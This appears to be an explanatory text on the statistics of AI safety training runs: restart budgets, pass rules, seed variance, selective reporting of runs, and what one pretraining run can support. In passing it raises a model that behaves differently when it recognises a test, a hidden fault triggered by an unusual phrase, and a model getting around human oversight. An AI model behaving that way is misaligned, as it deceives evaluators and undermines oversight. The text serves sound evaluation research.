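| Budget (thousand steps) | Successful runs | Expected cost (thousand steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 | 36.5 |
| 18 | 6 | 27.2 |
| 22 | 7 | 25.6 |
| 30 | 8 | 25.4 |
| 40 | 8 | 27.9 |

A very short budget cuts off runs that were about to succeed, but a longer one wastes more steps on runs that may never succeed. Restarting a run saves time on average once its expected remaining time is longer than the expected time of a fresh attempt. *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007) applied this to small neural networks, a few of which took far longer to train than the rest. Restarting any run that hadn't finished after 418 epochs cut the expected training time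 by 40%, to about 547 epochs.

The developer would need new runs to check the 30-thousand-step budget from her table before adopting it. It looks best partly because her slowest successful run happened to reach the property then, and the best budget might differ after another ten runs. A shorter budget can also change the training. Many recipes lower the learning rate gradually over the planned length of a run, so the first 30 thousand steps of a 40-thousand-step run differ from a run planned for 30 thousand.

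### When restarting is a fair assumption

The formula's most important assumption is that the developer detects every failure and discards the model. Hoos and Stützle studied algorithms that return only correct answers, but a safety test can pass a bad model. In the earlier calculation, a model with a true violation rate of 3% passed a confirmation test with a 2% limit about 3% of the time. If all her failing runs produced models with that violation rate and all her good models passed, fewer than 1% of the models she accepted would be bad. But with a recipe that succeeded only 10% of the time, she would test nine bad models for every good one, and about 21% of the models she accepted would be bad.

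A weakness the test doesn't cover at all is worse, because restarting can't remove it. If she releases whatever the first run produces, the expected time with restarts is irrelevant, and one release in five will miss the target.

The formula also assumes that each restart has the same chance of success, independent of the previous ones. If the runs fail because of the base model, a new fine-tuning seed may not help. The formula further assumes that training stops when the model reaches the target. In the developer's earlier definition, a run's result depended on the checkpoint at the end of the budget. Every run would then take 40 thousand steps, and if 80% still succeeded, the expected number of steps to a success would be 40/0.8, or 50 thousand.

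Two recipes can take the same expected number of training steps to reach the property and still suit different people. A recipe that always takes 28 thousand steps has about the same expected total as the developer's, which fails a fifth of the time, but someone who can do only one run should choose the recipe that always succeeds. A report should therefore give the expected number of steps alongside the success count, not in place of it.

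The developer should publish the times for all ten runs, the interval between tests and the final scores of the two censored runs. Her summary could then be: "Eight of ten runs reached the safety target within a budget of 40 thousand steps (95% lower confidence bound on the success probability: 0.49). The median time across all ten runs, including two censored at 40 thousand steps, was 17 thousand steps."

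## Setting variance allowances and judging a claim

If eight of ten runs reach the safety target, readers still need a standard for deciding whether eight is enough. Training benchmarks set this standard in advance with a *variance allowance*, which is either a stated tolerance for run-to-run differences or a rule that excuses a set number of deviating runs. Safety teams can do the same, but they need stricter allowances than MLPerf's, which are meant to make speed comparisons fair. They also have to choose the allowance before training, because it is easy to find one that fits results they have already seen.

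### Tolerances, dropped runs and margins

A *tolerance around an average* shows how far a published figure might move if someone repeated the runs. For example, MLCommons gives ±5% for most of its training times, which protects buyers from paying extra for a machine that was faster only by chance.

*Permission to drop extreme runs* keeps one unusual run from dominating an average. The draft science rules from MLCommons let a submitter remove stragglers, but they also require a separate log for each model and an ordinary time to convergence alongside the group's time. In a safety study, the extreme run often matters most. If a developer drops the worst of her ten runs, she may be excluding the only model that helps with 40% of harmful requests. She can leave such runs out of a typical training time, as long as her success count includes them.

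A *safety margin* is the required gap between the measured result and the limit. It protects the model's users from a training recipe that passed by luck.

### Why a safety limit needs a one-sided margin

A symmetric tolerance suits speed measurements because errors in either direction do similar damage. If a published time is 5% too long, the submitter loses sales, and if it is 5% too short, a competitor loses them. Overestimating a violation rate makes the developer do some extra training, but underestimating it can put an unsafe model into use. A tolerance of ±0.5 percentage points around a 2% limit would raise the limit to 2.5%.

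Suppose a model's true violation rate is exactly 2%, and the developer tests it on 1,000 prompts. If she passes any model with up to 20 violations, this one passes a little over half the time. If she allows only 12, it passes about 4% of the time. The difference of eight violations is her margin. The margin also causes more good models to fail. A model with a true rate of 1% almost always passes when the limit is 20, but passes about 79% of the time when the limit is 12. A larger test reduces this problem. With 4,000 prompts, she could allow a measured rate of about 1.6% instead of 1.2% and have similar protection.

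The margin for a recipe must also cover the differences between runs. With ten runs and a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the measured average must be at most about 1.8% to show that the recipe's long-run average meets the limit. To show that 95% of future runs will meet the limit, the measured average must be at most about 1.1%, by the tolerance bound described earlier.

The developer should state her margin in percentage points, not as a share of the average. *Safety for Whom?* leaves out coefficients of variation because dividing by an average near zero makes small differences look large. Two runs with violation rates of 0.2% and 0.4% have a coefficient of variation of 47%, even though they differ by only two responses on 1,000 prompts.

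An allowance based on one setup may also be wrong for another. MLCommons' *Contributing*, a guide for writers of the suite's reference programs, lists the coefficient of variation of the amount of training needed at several batch sizes. For Llama 3.1 8B it rises from 3% at a batch size of 16 to 7% at 128, but for BERT it falls from 9% at 256 to 3% at 16,384. A developer who changes the batch size therefore can't predict whether the spread will grow or shrink. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* similarly warns that applying its 7.7-point range between seeds to other recipes or model families is only an assumption.

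### What a pass rule accepts

A pass rule says how many runs must succeed before the developer accepts a recipe. It can lead to two errors. A *false acceptance* approves a recipe that misses the target too often, and a *false rejection* turns down a recipe that is reliable enough. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least four of five succeed is

5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵.

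The table gives the chance of acceptance under this rule and four others.

| Rule | Success probability 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 19% | 74% | 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 60% |
| At least 9 of 10 | 1% | 38% | 91% |
| At least 18 of 20 | 0.02% | 21% | 92% |

If a recipe fails half the time, a rule that requires at least four successes in five runs will still accept it almost one time in five. Requiring at least nine successes in ten runs nearly eliminates that error and still accepts most recipes with a success probability of 0.95. Neither rule is good at distinguishing a success probability of 0.8 from one of 0.95, which takes more runs.

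The number of runs matters as much as the share that must succeed. Before MLCommons adopts a proposed target, it requires every seed in a trial of roughly 10 to 100 seeds to reach it. A program that succeeds in 95% of runs would pass this test 60% of the time with ten seeds and less than 1% of the time with 100.

To choose a rule, the developer can compare what the errors would cost. Say half of the recipes she tries have a success probability of 0.8, which she considers too low, and half have 0.95, which is good enough. If she measures everything in training runs, the expected cost of a rule is

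0.5 × (chance of accepting a 0.8 recipe) × (loss from a false acceptance) + 0.5 × (chance of rejecting a 0.95 recipe) × (loss from a false rejection) + number of runs.

| Rule | False acceptance costs 100 runs, false rejection 20 | False acceptance costs 20 runs, false rejection 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 23.6 | 19.6 |
| At least 4 of 5 | 42.1 | **13.5** |
| 10 of 10 | **19.4** | 31.1 |
| At least 9 of 10 | 29.7 | 18.1 |
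| At least 18 of 20 | 31.1 | 25.8 |

The best rule in one column is the worst or nearly the worst in the other. A team screening early ideas, where discarding a good one is the more serious mistake, can reasonably accept four successful runs out of five. A team about to rely on a recipe for every future release should require ten out of ten.

These costs are guesses, and a developer may not want to assign a cost to an unsafe release at all. She can instead cap the chance of a false acceptance. To accept a recipe with a 0.8 success rate at most 5% of the time, she could require 14 successes in 14 runs, but that would reject a recipe with a 0.95 success rate about half the time. Requiring at least 28 successes in 30 runs meets the same cap and accepts the 0.95 recipe 81% of the time.

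### Comparing two recipes with three runs each

Many safety papers claim that a new recipe is better than an old one, often on the basis of three runs or fewer. Suppose each recipe has three runs and a run-to-run standard deviation of 3.44 points, as in the 150-model study. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

3.44 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.8 points.

A two-sided *t*-test on six runs has four degrees of freedom, which gives a multiplier of 2.78 at the 5% level. The difference must therefore reach 2.78 × 2.8, or about 7.8 points, to be significant.

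If the averages differ by 5 points, the 95% interval for the true difference extends from −2.8 to 12.8 points. The interval includes zero, but this doesn't show that the recipes are equally safe, because three runs of each would detect a real difference of 5 points only a little more than a quarter of the time. With one run of each, even the order of the recipes is doubtful. It was wrong in 23.4% of comparisons in the 150-model study. If the developer already knew the standard deviation from many earlier runs, the multiplier would fall to 1.96 and a difference of 5.5 points would be enough to exclude zero.

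Yu and colleagues used a simpler check for DACE and MAGIC, comparing each difference with the larger of the two standard deviations. With three runs per method and equal spreads, a difference must be at least about 2.3 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. The large safety gains are well above this threshold. The smallest gain they rely on is in AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. DACE won 36.0% of these comparisons and MAGIC 33.2%, a difference of 2.5 standard deviations, and a *t*-test gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. But Yu and colleagues compared the methods on 17 measures, which at the 5% level would produce nearly one false positive on average, so this gain is less certain than it looks.

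The comparison is also weaker if only one side has repeated runs. *HARC* (2026), which proposes another method of safety training, reports three seeds for that method but only one for each trained alternative. The three seeds show how stable the new method is, but any of the alternatives may have had an unlucky run. With three runs against one, and the same spread as before, the standard error is 4.0 points. The multiplier rises to 4.30 because only three runs are used to estimate the spread, so a difference would have to reach about 17 points. Two runs of each method would require the same total number of runs and lower this threshold to about 15 points.

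Retraining every competing method is expensive, and many papers instead copy results from earlier publications. Yu and colleagues copied MAGIC's figures for their main tables but also retrained MAGIC to check them. Across 11 measures, their results differed from the published ones by 0.34 points on average and by 0.75 at most. A team that copies figures should do at least this check, since a difference in the judge or the prompts could otherwise be mistaken for an improvement.

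### How picking runs makes a recipe look better

The easiest way to exaggerate a recipe's safety is to train it several times and report the best run. Suppose the recipe has an average violation rate of 20% and its runs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the developer would report about 14.8%. The effect grows with the number of runs she tries:

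| Runs tried | Average understatement of the violation rate | Chance of beating one run of an identical recipe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 points | 75% |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 83% |
| 10 | 5.2 points | 91% |
| 20 | 6.3 points | 95% |

The last column follows from symmetry. If one team trains a recipe ten times and another trains the same recipe once, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to be the best, so the first team has the better result 10 times out of 11. Choosing the best run also distorts pass-or-fail results. A recipe that succeeds 30% of the time has a 97% chance of producing at least one success in ten runs.

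For a checkpoint claim, the developer can pick the best model as long as they retest it and publish the second score. With a noise level of 1.4 points, the best of ten models would score about 0.8 points worse on average on the retest.

A developer with only two runs can still choose which one to report. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, one defense kept a refusal rate of 50% after an attack, while the combined defense kept 20% in one run and 40% in another. The gap between the defenses is 30 points or 10, depending on the run. The paper reports both runs and notes that neither gap is significant with only ten prompts. Yu and colleagues' main tables show one "representative" run of DACE, but an appendix lists all three. The representative run had 6.8% unsafe responses, close to the average of 6.9%, so the choice did not flatter the result. A developer who wants to show one run can avoid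 doubts about selection by always showing the median run.

A developer can also improve her results by calling failures technical faults. Eight successes in ten runs give a lower confidence bound of 0.49. If she removes the two failing runs as faulty, she has eight successes in eight runs and a bound of 0.69. Real faults do happen, so she should define them beforehand by cause, such as a disk error in the machine's log. Someone who hasn't seen the safety scores should then decide which runs to exclude. A run whose loss diverged should still count, because the training recipe produced that outcome.

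Giving only the failed runs more training has a similar effect. Suppose 70% of runs meet the target at step 600 and 70% meet it at step 900. Out of 100 runs, 61 pass both times, nine pass only at step 600 and nine only at step 900. A developer who continues just the 30 failures to step 900 will count 79 successes, although the recipe succeeds 70% of the time at either step. To measure the success rate at step 900, she would have to continue all 100 runs and count the passes there. Longer training can also repair one part of the target and break another. *Safety for Whom?* found that longer training sometimes reduced refusals of harmless requests while increasing compliance with harmful ones.

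Finally, she might tune the seed like any other setting. This is the same as reporting the best run, and the benefit probably won't last if the data, the software or even the hardware changes, since Chang and colleagues got clearly different models when they reused a seed. She can rule this out by fixing the list of seeds in advance, for example 1 to 10, or by having someone outside the team draw them.

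### When a result looks too good

MLPerf uses reference convergence points to catch submissions that converge suspiciously fast. A safety team needs a similar check, but the team should investigate unusually good results rather than reject them, because a new safety recipe is supposed to be better than the old one.

A success count that is unlikely given earlier results is a warning sign. If similar recipes have succeeded about 80% of the time, a new recipe with the same success rate would succeed in all 20 of 20 runs only about 1% of the time. The new recipe may be better, or someone may have left out the failures. This check is only useful if the earlier success rate comes from enough runs. MLCommons asks for at least twice as many reference runs as a submission needs, so that the reference is less likely to be a result of luck.

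Scores from separate training runs can also be too similar. They should vary at least as much as scores from repeated tests of one checkpoint. Suppose repeated tests have a standard deviation of 0.37 points, as in the earlier table of refusal rates, but five separate runs have a standard deviation of only 0.1. If measurement noise were the only source of variation, a spread that small would occur about 1% of the time. The most likely explanation is a mistake, such as testing the same checkpoint five times.

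The investigation should begin with the test prompts. *HARC* checked that none of the prompts from several of its attack tests were in its training data, although one training set covered similar topics. Exact matching misses reworded copies, so new prompts written by someone outside the team are a stronger check. The developer should also test the starting model, which may already meet the target.

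A second judge is just as important, especially if the first was used in training, as DACE's was. An outsider should also compare the number of runs in the report with the number in the computing logs.

Some errors will only turn up after publication. MLCommons keeps a public log of the results it has changed or invalidated, and a safety team could easily do the same.

### A reporting form

A reader of the claim "Our safety fine-tuning reliably produces models that don't help with harmful requests" can't tell how many runs it rests on, what counted as help or what "reliably" means. The developer could answer these questions in ten fields. The entries below are invented and use her earlier safety target.

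| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type of claim | Recipe claim, limited to fine-tuning one named base model |
| Recipe | Base model version, 10,000 training examples, settings and code version; 600 steps |
| Safety target | Harmful compliance at most 2%, plus the limits on harmless refusals and capability; fixed before the first run |
| Measurement | 1,000 harmful prompts, one response each at temperature 0.7; named judge, with people rereading every flagged response |
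| What varied | Initial values of the added weights, data order and dropout; seeds 1 to 10, listed in advance |
| Runs | 10 planned, 11 started; one stopped at step 140 after a disk error, before any safety test, and restarted with the same seed |
| Pass rule | At least 9 of 10 |
| Outcome | 8 of 10 succeeded; 95% lower bound on the success probability 0.49; rule not met |
| Score of every run | Harmful compliance 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 39 and 41%; other scores in an attached file |
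| Selection and changes | No run or checkpoint selected; no changes to the target, budget or prompts after the first run |

Her claim is now: "Fine-tuning this base model met the safety target in eight of ten runs, one fewer than the plan required. The eight successful models gave substantial help with 0.6–1.5% of harmful requests, and the other two with 39% and 41%." This is far less impressive than the original claim, and it omits "reliably" because the results don't support that word.

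A reader with little time should compare the number of runs started with the number in the results, since most of the selection problems above leave a gap between the two. Small gaps are normal, and the developer only needs to explain them. *Safety for Whom?* explains a single missing score and notes that its comparison of seeds therefore uses 35 pairs of results for each measure instead of 36.

The form also helps readers decide which results they can compare. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who compares two results to identify differences such as version, division and number of chips. They forbid comparisons with results from outside MLPerf. Safety researchers have no common rules that would enforce such a ban, but they can state any difference in the prompts, the judge or the sampling settings. A ranking by violation rate may mean very little if the judges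 differ.

### Keeping the cost down

Few teams can afford ten large training runs. Benchmarks take cost into account too, and MLCommons asks for only three runs of Llama 3.1 405B. But that benchmark has a coefficient of variation of just 3–4%, compared with 8–10% for a Llama 2 fine-tuning benchmark that requires ten runs. A safety team can't assume that its expensive recipe will be as steady.

But the developer rarely needs every run in her plan. Under the "at least nine of ten" rule, she can stop after the second failure, because the recipe can no longer pass, or after the ninth success, because it can no longer fail. Stopping at these points doesn't change any of the acceptance probabilities. It does change the average number of runs:

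| Success probability | Average number of runs | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 38% |
| 0.95 | 9.1 | 91% |

She therefore uses most of her runs on recipes that are worth the effort. Stopping early saves more runs when the claim is stronger. To claim a success probability of at least 0.95, she needs 59 successes without a failure, but she can stop at the first failure. A recipe with a success probability of 0.8 would take five runs on average, while one at 0.99 would take about 45.

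Training one model at a time is slow, so she may prefer to work in stages. She could train three models at once, stop if at least two fail, and otherwise train the remaining seven. If the recipe fails half the time, she has a 50% chance of stopping after the first three runs.

A researcher should write the stopping rule into her plan before the first run, and her claim should match that rule. If the rule requires at least nine of ten runs to succeed, passing supports a success probability of at least 0.61 with 95% confidence, even if she stopped after nine successes in a row. If she stops early because of failures, she should report that the recipe didn't pass and list the runs she completed.

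The first stage can be as small as one extra run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* needed only that to compare seeds, and it advises other researchers to compare seeds before they compare recipes.

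## What a single large training run can support

Developers of the largest models often can't afford a second pretraining run, so they usually pretrain such a model once and can't measure how much another run would differ. Sample variance can't be calculated from a single run because the formula divides by *n* − 1, which is zero. One large run can still support strong claims about the model it produced, but it supports much weaker claims about the recipe. Cheaper experiments can stand in for full reruns, but none captures everything a full rerun would.

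### What ten full pretraining runs cost and measured

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, pretrained ten language models with 7 billion parameters each on 210 billion tokens. The runs differed only in the seed for the initial weights, and all ten read the data in the same order. Each run kept 256 A100 graphics processors busy for 50,000 steps of 4.3 seconds, which comes to

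256 × 50,000 × 4.3 / 3,600 ≈ 15,300 processor-hours.

All ten runs took about 153,000 processor-hours. Chang and colleagues give this amount of computation as a reason their own largest models have only one billion parameters. Computation grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so training a model with 405 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would need about 1,100 times as much as one of these runs. At the same efficiency, that would take roughly 17 million processor-hours.

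Testing a model takes far less compute than training it. Madaan and colleagues used about 28 processor-hours to test one checkpoint on 13 benchmarks, less than 0.2% of the compute for a training run. The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, but not safety. The table shows five of them. The last column gives the standard error for a single model, calculated by dividing the published 95% margin of error by 1.96.

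| Benchmark | Questions | Average final score | Standard deviation across seeds | Standard error from one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 points | 0.47 points |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11,313 | 42.7% | 0.45 points | 0.42 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 6,511 | 29.1% | 0.87 points | 0.55 points |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 points | 2.03 points |
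| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 points | 4.23 points |

The standard deviation across seeds is larger than the standard error from a single run on five of Madaan and colleagues' 14 measures (they tested one benchmark in two formats). An error bar from one run is clearly too narrow on those measures to support a claim about the recipe. Madaan and colleagues conclude that the spread across seeds is generally well below the 95% margin from a single run, but they compare one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors.

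These figures are a poor guide to how much safety scores vary between runs. In the 150-model study, failure rates differed by 3.4 points between runs of one recipe, more than the spread on any of these benchmarks. Nobody appears to have measured this variation for safety at 7 billion parameters.

### The argument that one tested checkpoint is enough

A developer can reasonably argue that reliability across training runs doesn't matter for a release. Her users, like the hospital that installs one model, need only a claim about the checkpoint they use, because a model that was never trained can't harm anyone.

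For a claim about that checkpoint, she is right. If it gives no harmful responses to 3,000 fresh prompts, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.1%

on prompts of the same kind. More training runs wouldn't tighten this bound, but more prompts would.

Repeating the evaluation on the same prompts helps less. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images and video, tested one fixed model on five of its tasks with three random seeds. The standard deviations were all below 0.5 points, as expected for a model that always picks its most probable next word. The paper cautions against using these figures to judge whether two models differ, because the choice of test questions causes much more uncertainty. It also calls the result "seed variance", the term Madaan and colleagues use for the spread across ten pretraining runs. Readers who see "three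 seeds" in a paper therefore need to check whether the seeds changed the training or only the test.

The focus on one model also fits how engineers argue for safety. Safety-critical industries have long used *safety cases*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Tests of one checkpoint are the right kind of evidence for such an argument if the argument is about that checkpoint. If the argument also claims that the training method reliably prevents some behaviour, that claim needs evidence from other runs.

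### Where the argument fails

Test results become less reliable when the developer pretrains again, even on the same data. Chang and colleagues compared reusable attack wordings on pairs of models. When one wording beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on the first model, the order reversed 2.2% of the time on a second model built on the same base, and 25.3% of the time on a model from another pretraining run on the same data. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed in 8.9% of cases across pretraining runs, compared with 0.05% for a shared base. A developer who prepares the next model mainly for the attacks that worked best on the last one may therefore be defending against the wrong ones. A successor model usually also has new data and a new design, which makes the old results an even weaker guide.

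An ordinary update can weaken a model's refusals without any new pretraining. Lu and colleagues' web and safety branches looked nearly the same after fine-tuning, but the same preference training then cut refusals on the unsafe prompts in XSTest by 51.9 points in the web branch and 35.7 in the safety branch. On AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests, refusals fell by 11.7 and 8.4 points. Lu and colleagues recommend that developers report the data a checkpoint was last pretrained on along with its scores, which adds no expense.

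Running each training recipe once can't establish that a new one is safer than an old one, because the comparison assumes that either recipe would give about the same score if it were run again. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* compares this to claiming that two objects differ in length without first measuring one of them twice to see how precise the ruler is. A checkpoint's pattern of failures also identifies its pretraining run more reliably than its pretraining data. When Chang and colleagues tried to identify the pretraining data from a run they hadn't used as a reference, they succeeded in only 24 of 50 attempts, compared with the two expected from guessing.

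Rare failures are a problem even if the weights never change. A violation rate of 0.1% is compatible with 3,000 clean responses, and it would mean about 1,000 harmful responses to a million harmful requests. Some faults may also appear only under conditions that the test doesn't include. Suppose some runs of a recipe produce a model with a hidden fault, such as helping with any request that contains an unusual phrase, and the developer's tests catch the fault half the time. If one run in five has it, the chance that a model has the fault despite passing is

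(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%.

If only one run in 100 has the fault, the chance is about 0.5%. The developer sees the same clean test result in both cases, so she can't tell from a single run which case she is in. Other runs would also help her find the fault, because if one model showed it plainly, she would know what to look for in the rest.

### What each substitute varies

Developers who can't repeat the full recipe can repeat part of it, or all of it on a smaller scale. These substitutes differ in how much of the full recipe's randomness they include.

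| Substitute | What varies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated post-training from one base model | Order of the examples, any new weights, responses sampled during training | Chance in pretraining |
| Full reruns of a small model | All the randomness in the recipe | Effects of model size and longer training |
| Branches from a late checkpoint | The last part of pretraining and whatever follows | Chance in the earlier part |
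| Neighbouring checkpoints of one run | The most recent training steps | Differences between runs |
| Resampled responses | The model's random choice of words | All differences in weights |

**Repeated post-training** measures the variation that matters to most developers, because they will keep the same base model for a while. It underestimates the variation for the full recipe, which includes pretraining. In the 150-model study, pretraining accounted for about 63% of the variance in failure rates within a recipe. If that share held for a developer's model, a standard deviation of 1 point across post-training runs would imply 1.6 points for the full recipe (1/√0.37).

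However, there is little reason to trust that conversion for another model, because the shares were very uncertain even for the models in the study. Chang and colleagues also mention earlier work on BERT in which a new fine-tuning seed changed task predictions more than a new pretraining seed did, although measures of bias shifted with the pretraining seed. The relative effect of the two seeds seems to depend on the model and the behaviour.

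**Full reruns of a small model** are the only substitute that includes every source of chance. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs about 1% of the large run's computation, so ten such runs would add about 10%. However, the spread may not be the same at full size. Madaan and colleagues found that it stayed fairly constant as scores rose during training, and suggest that their estimates may therefore hold for longer runs.

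Their results on MMLU show how this can go wrong. In the standard format, all the 7-billion-parameter models still scored about as well as guessing after 210 billion tokens. The standard deviation across seeds was only 0.57 points, but that doesn't measure how much the models would differ once they could answer the questions. When the team trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the same mixture for longer, its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. A safety failure that requires some skill, such as recognising a test and behaving differently in it, could likewise be absent from every small run. The developer should measure the spread at two or more sizes if she can, and report it as a small-model result.

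**Branches from a late checkpoint** require much less training. Lu and colleagues' six branches together added about 6% to the pretraining. But the branches differed in their data, and the three seeds covered only fine-tuning, preference training and evaluation, so the results don't show how much the outcome of the final stretch of pretraining would vary by chance. A developer could measure that by giving every branch the same data in a different order.

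The spread between branches also depends on which checkpoint they start from. When MLCommons built its Llama 3.1 405B benchmark, runs from an early checkpoint varied much more than runs from Meta's finished model. Branches from a late checkpoint may therefore agree closely because they share a model that has already settled, and another pretraining run might have settled differently.

**Neighbouring checkpoints** take almost no extra work to obtain, since developers save them anyway. They can show whether a score was still moving when training stopped, and whether the final checkpoint was unusually good. But they share nearly all their training history, so they can't show how much separate runs differ. Suppose the last three checkpoints of one run refuse 97.9%, 98.0% and 98.1% of harmful prompts, and those of another run refuse 94.7%, 94.8% and 94.9%. A developer with only one of these runs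 would see steady scores and no sign of the 3.2-point gap between the runs. Many recipes also lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes the last checkpoints more alike whether or not other runs would get similar scores.

Much of the change in score between checkpoints can be noise from the test. Madaan and colleagues measured how consistently scores rose over the 21 checkpoints of each run, on a scale where 1 means every checkpoint beat the one before. HellaSwag, with 10,042 questions, scored 0.99, and COPA, with 100, scored 0.56. Shortening a test to run it on more checkpoints can hide the differences the developer is looking for. When the team cut HellaSwag to a selection of 100 questions, the standard deviation across seeds rose from 0.21 to 2.06 points.

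**Resampled responses** are drawn repeatedly from a model whose trained weights stay fixed. Manoranjan and colleagues used them to evaluate SHARD, a method of fine-tuning models to answer sensitive questions more helpfully, because retraining all seven of their models from several seeds wasn't feasible. They sampled five sets of responses to the same 50 prompts from each of two fine-tuned models, and a judge compared each response with the original model's. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge found the fine-tuned model's response more helpful on 89.4% of prompts on average, with a standard deviation of 3.9 points. For Phi-4, the average was 70.7% and the standard deviation 3.1 points.

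Manoranjan and colleagues conclude that sampling noise alone doesn't explain their results, but that their resampling check "does not substitute for multi-seed retraining". This is fair. Resampling doesn't even capture all of the measurement noise, because the prompts stay the same. The five results for Phi-4 ranged from 66.0% to 75.5%, but the figure on the full test set was 64.5%, below that range.

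Retraining some of the models might have been feasible. The largest of the seven has 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuning it took under five hours on four graphics processors. Retraining one of the small models with two more seeds would probably have taken a few more hours, and would have been more informative about the method than further resampling. A developer with similar resources should retrain the model that takes the least compute to train before resampling the rest.

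### Comparing two models with one run each

A comparison of two single runs needs a standard deviation from somewhere else. If σ is the run-to-run standard deviation and both recipes have the same one, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of σ√2. To be significant at the 5% level, the difference has to exceed

1.96 × σ × √2 ≈ 2.8σ.

If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 3.44 points, as in the 150-model study, two recipes with one run each must differ by about 9.5 points for the difference to be convincing. If σ is 1 point, 2.8 points is enough. One run per recipe can therefore be enough to show a large effect, as long as the σ taken from other runs is about right.

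The test quickly becomes unreliable if the developer underestimates σ. Suppose she takes σ = 1 from repeated post-training, but the true value for the full recipe is 2. Two identical recipes would then differ by more than 2.8 points about a third of the time, and she would declare one of them safer. She should report where her σ came from and how large it would have to be to overturn the result (about 4.3 points for a 12-point difference), so that readers can judge whether a spread that large is plausible.

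### What developers and official bodies assess

Formal safety assessments tend to concern particular models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its risk assessment applies to covered models deployed to outside users. In some cases it also applies to models used internally, for risks that arise if a model gets around human oversight. An assessment like this can rest on one training run because it is about a model that already exists.

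The NIST guidance on evaluation statistics discussed earlier also mostly covers the uncertainty in testing a given model. Training benchmarks call for repeated runs, but even the Llama 3.1 405B benchmark does not repeat the original pretraining.

A developer can meet requirements of this kind without knowing how often its training recipe works. This matters when a company uses results from one model to reassure people about the next. Readers of a *system card*, the report a developer publishes with a new model, can check what the developer repeated. Running each test five times measures the noise in the tests. To measure the spread from post-training, the developer has to repeat the safety training, and a figure for the spread across the full recipe would require several pretraining runs.

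### Wording that one run supports

The evidence in this table is invented. Each row assumes only one pretraining run at full size.

| Evidence | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful responses to 3,000 fresh prompts | "With 95% confidence, this model's violation rate on prompts of this kind is below 0.1%." | "Our training prevents harmful responses." |
| Five sets of responses from one model | "The score varied by up to 2 points when we sampled new responses." | "The result is stable across seeds." |
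| Ten successful post-training runs out of ten | "Post-training this base model met the target in all ten runs." | "Models that we pretrain and post-train this way meet the target." |
| Ten full runs of a model with one billion parameters | "At one billion parameters, the standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. We have not measured it at full size." | "Our largest model's score is accurate to within 1.5 points." |
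| One model from each of two recipes, tested on the same prompts | "Model B refused more of these requests than model A." | "Recipe B is safer than recipe A." |

If the model from a single run clearly misses the target, the developer knows that the recipe doesn't always work, however many later runs succeed. A success shows only that the recipe can work, since after one success in one run the 95% lower confidence bound on its success probability is 5%.
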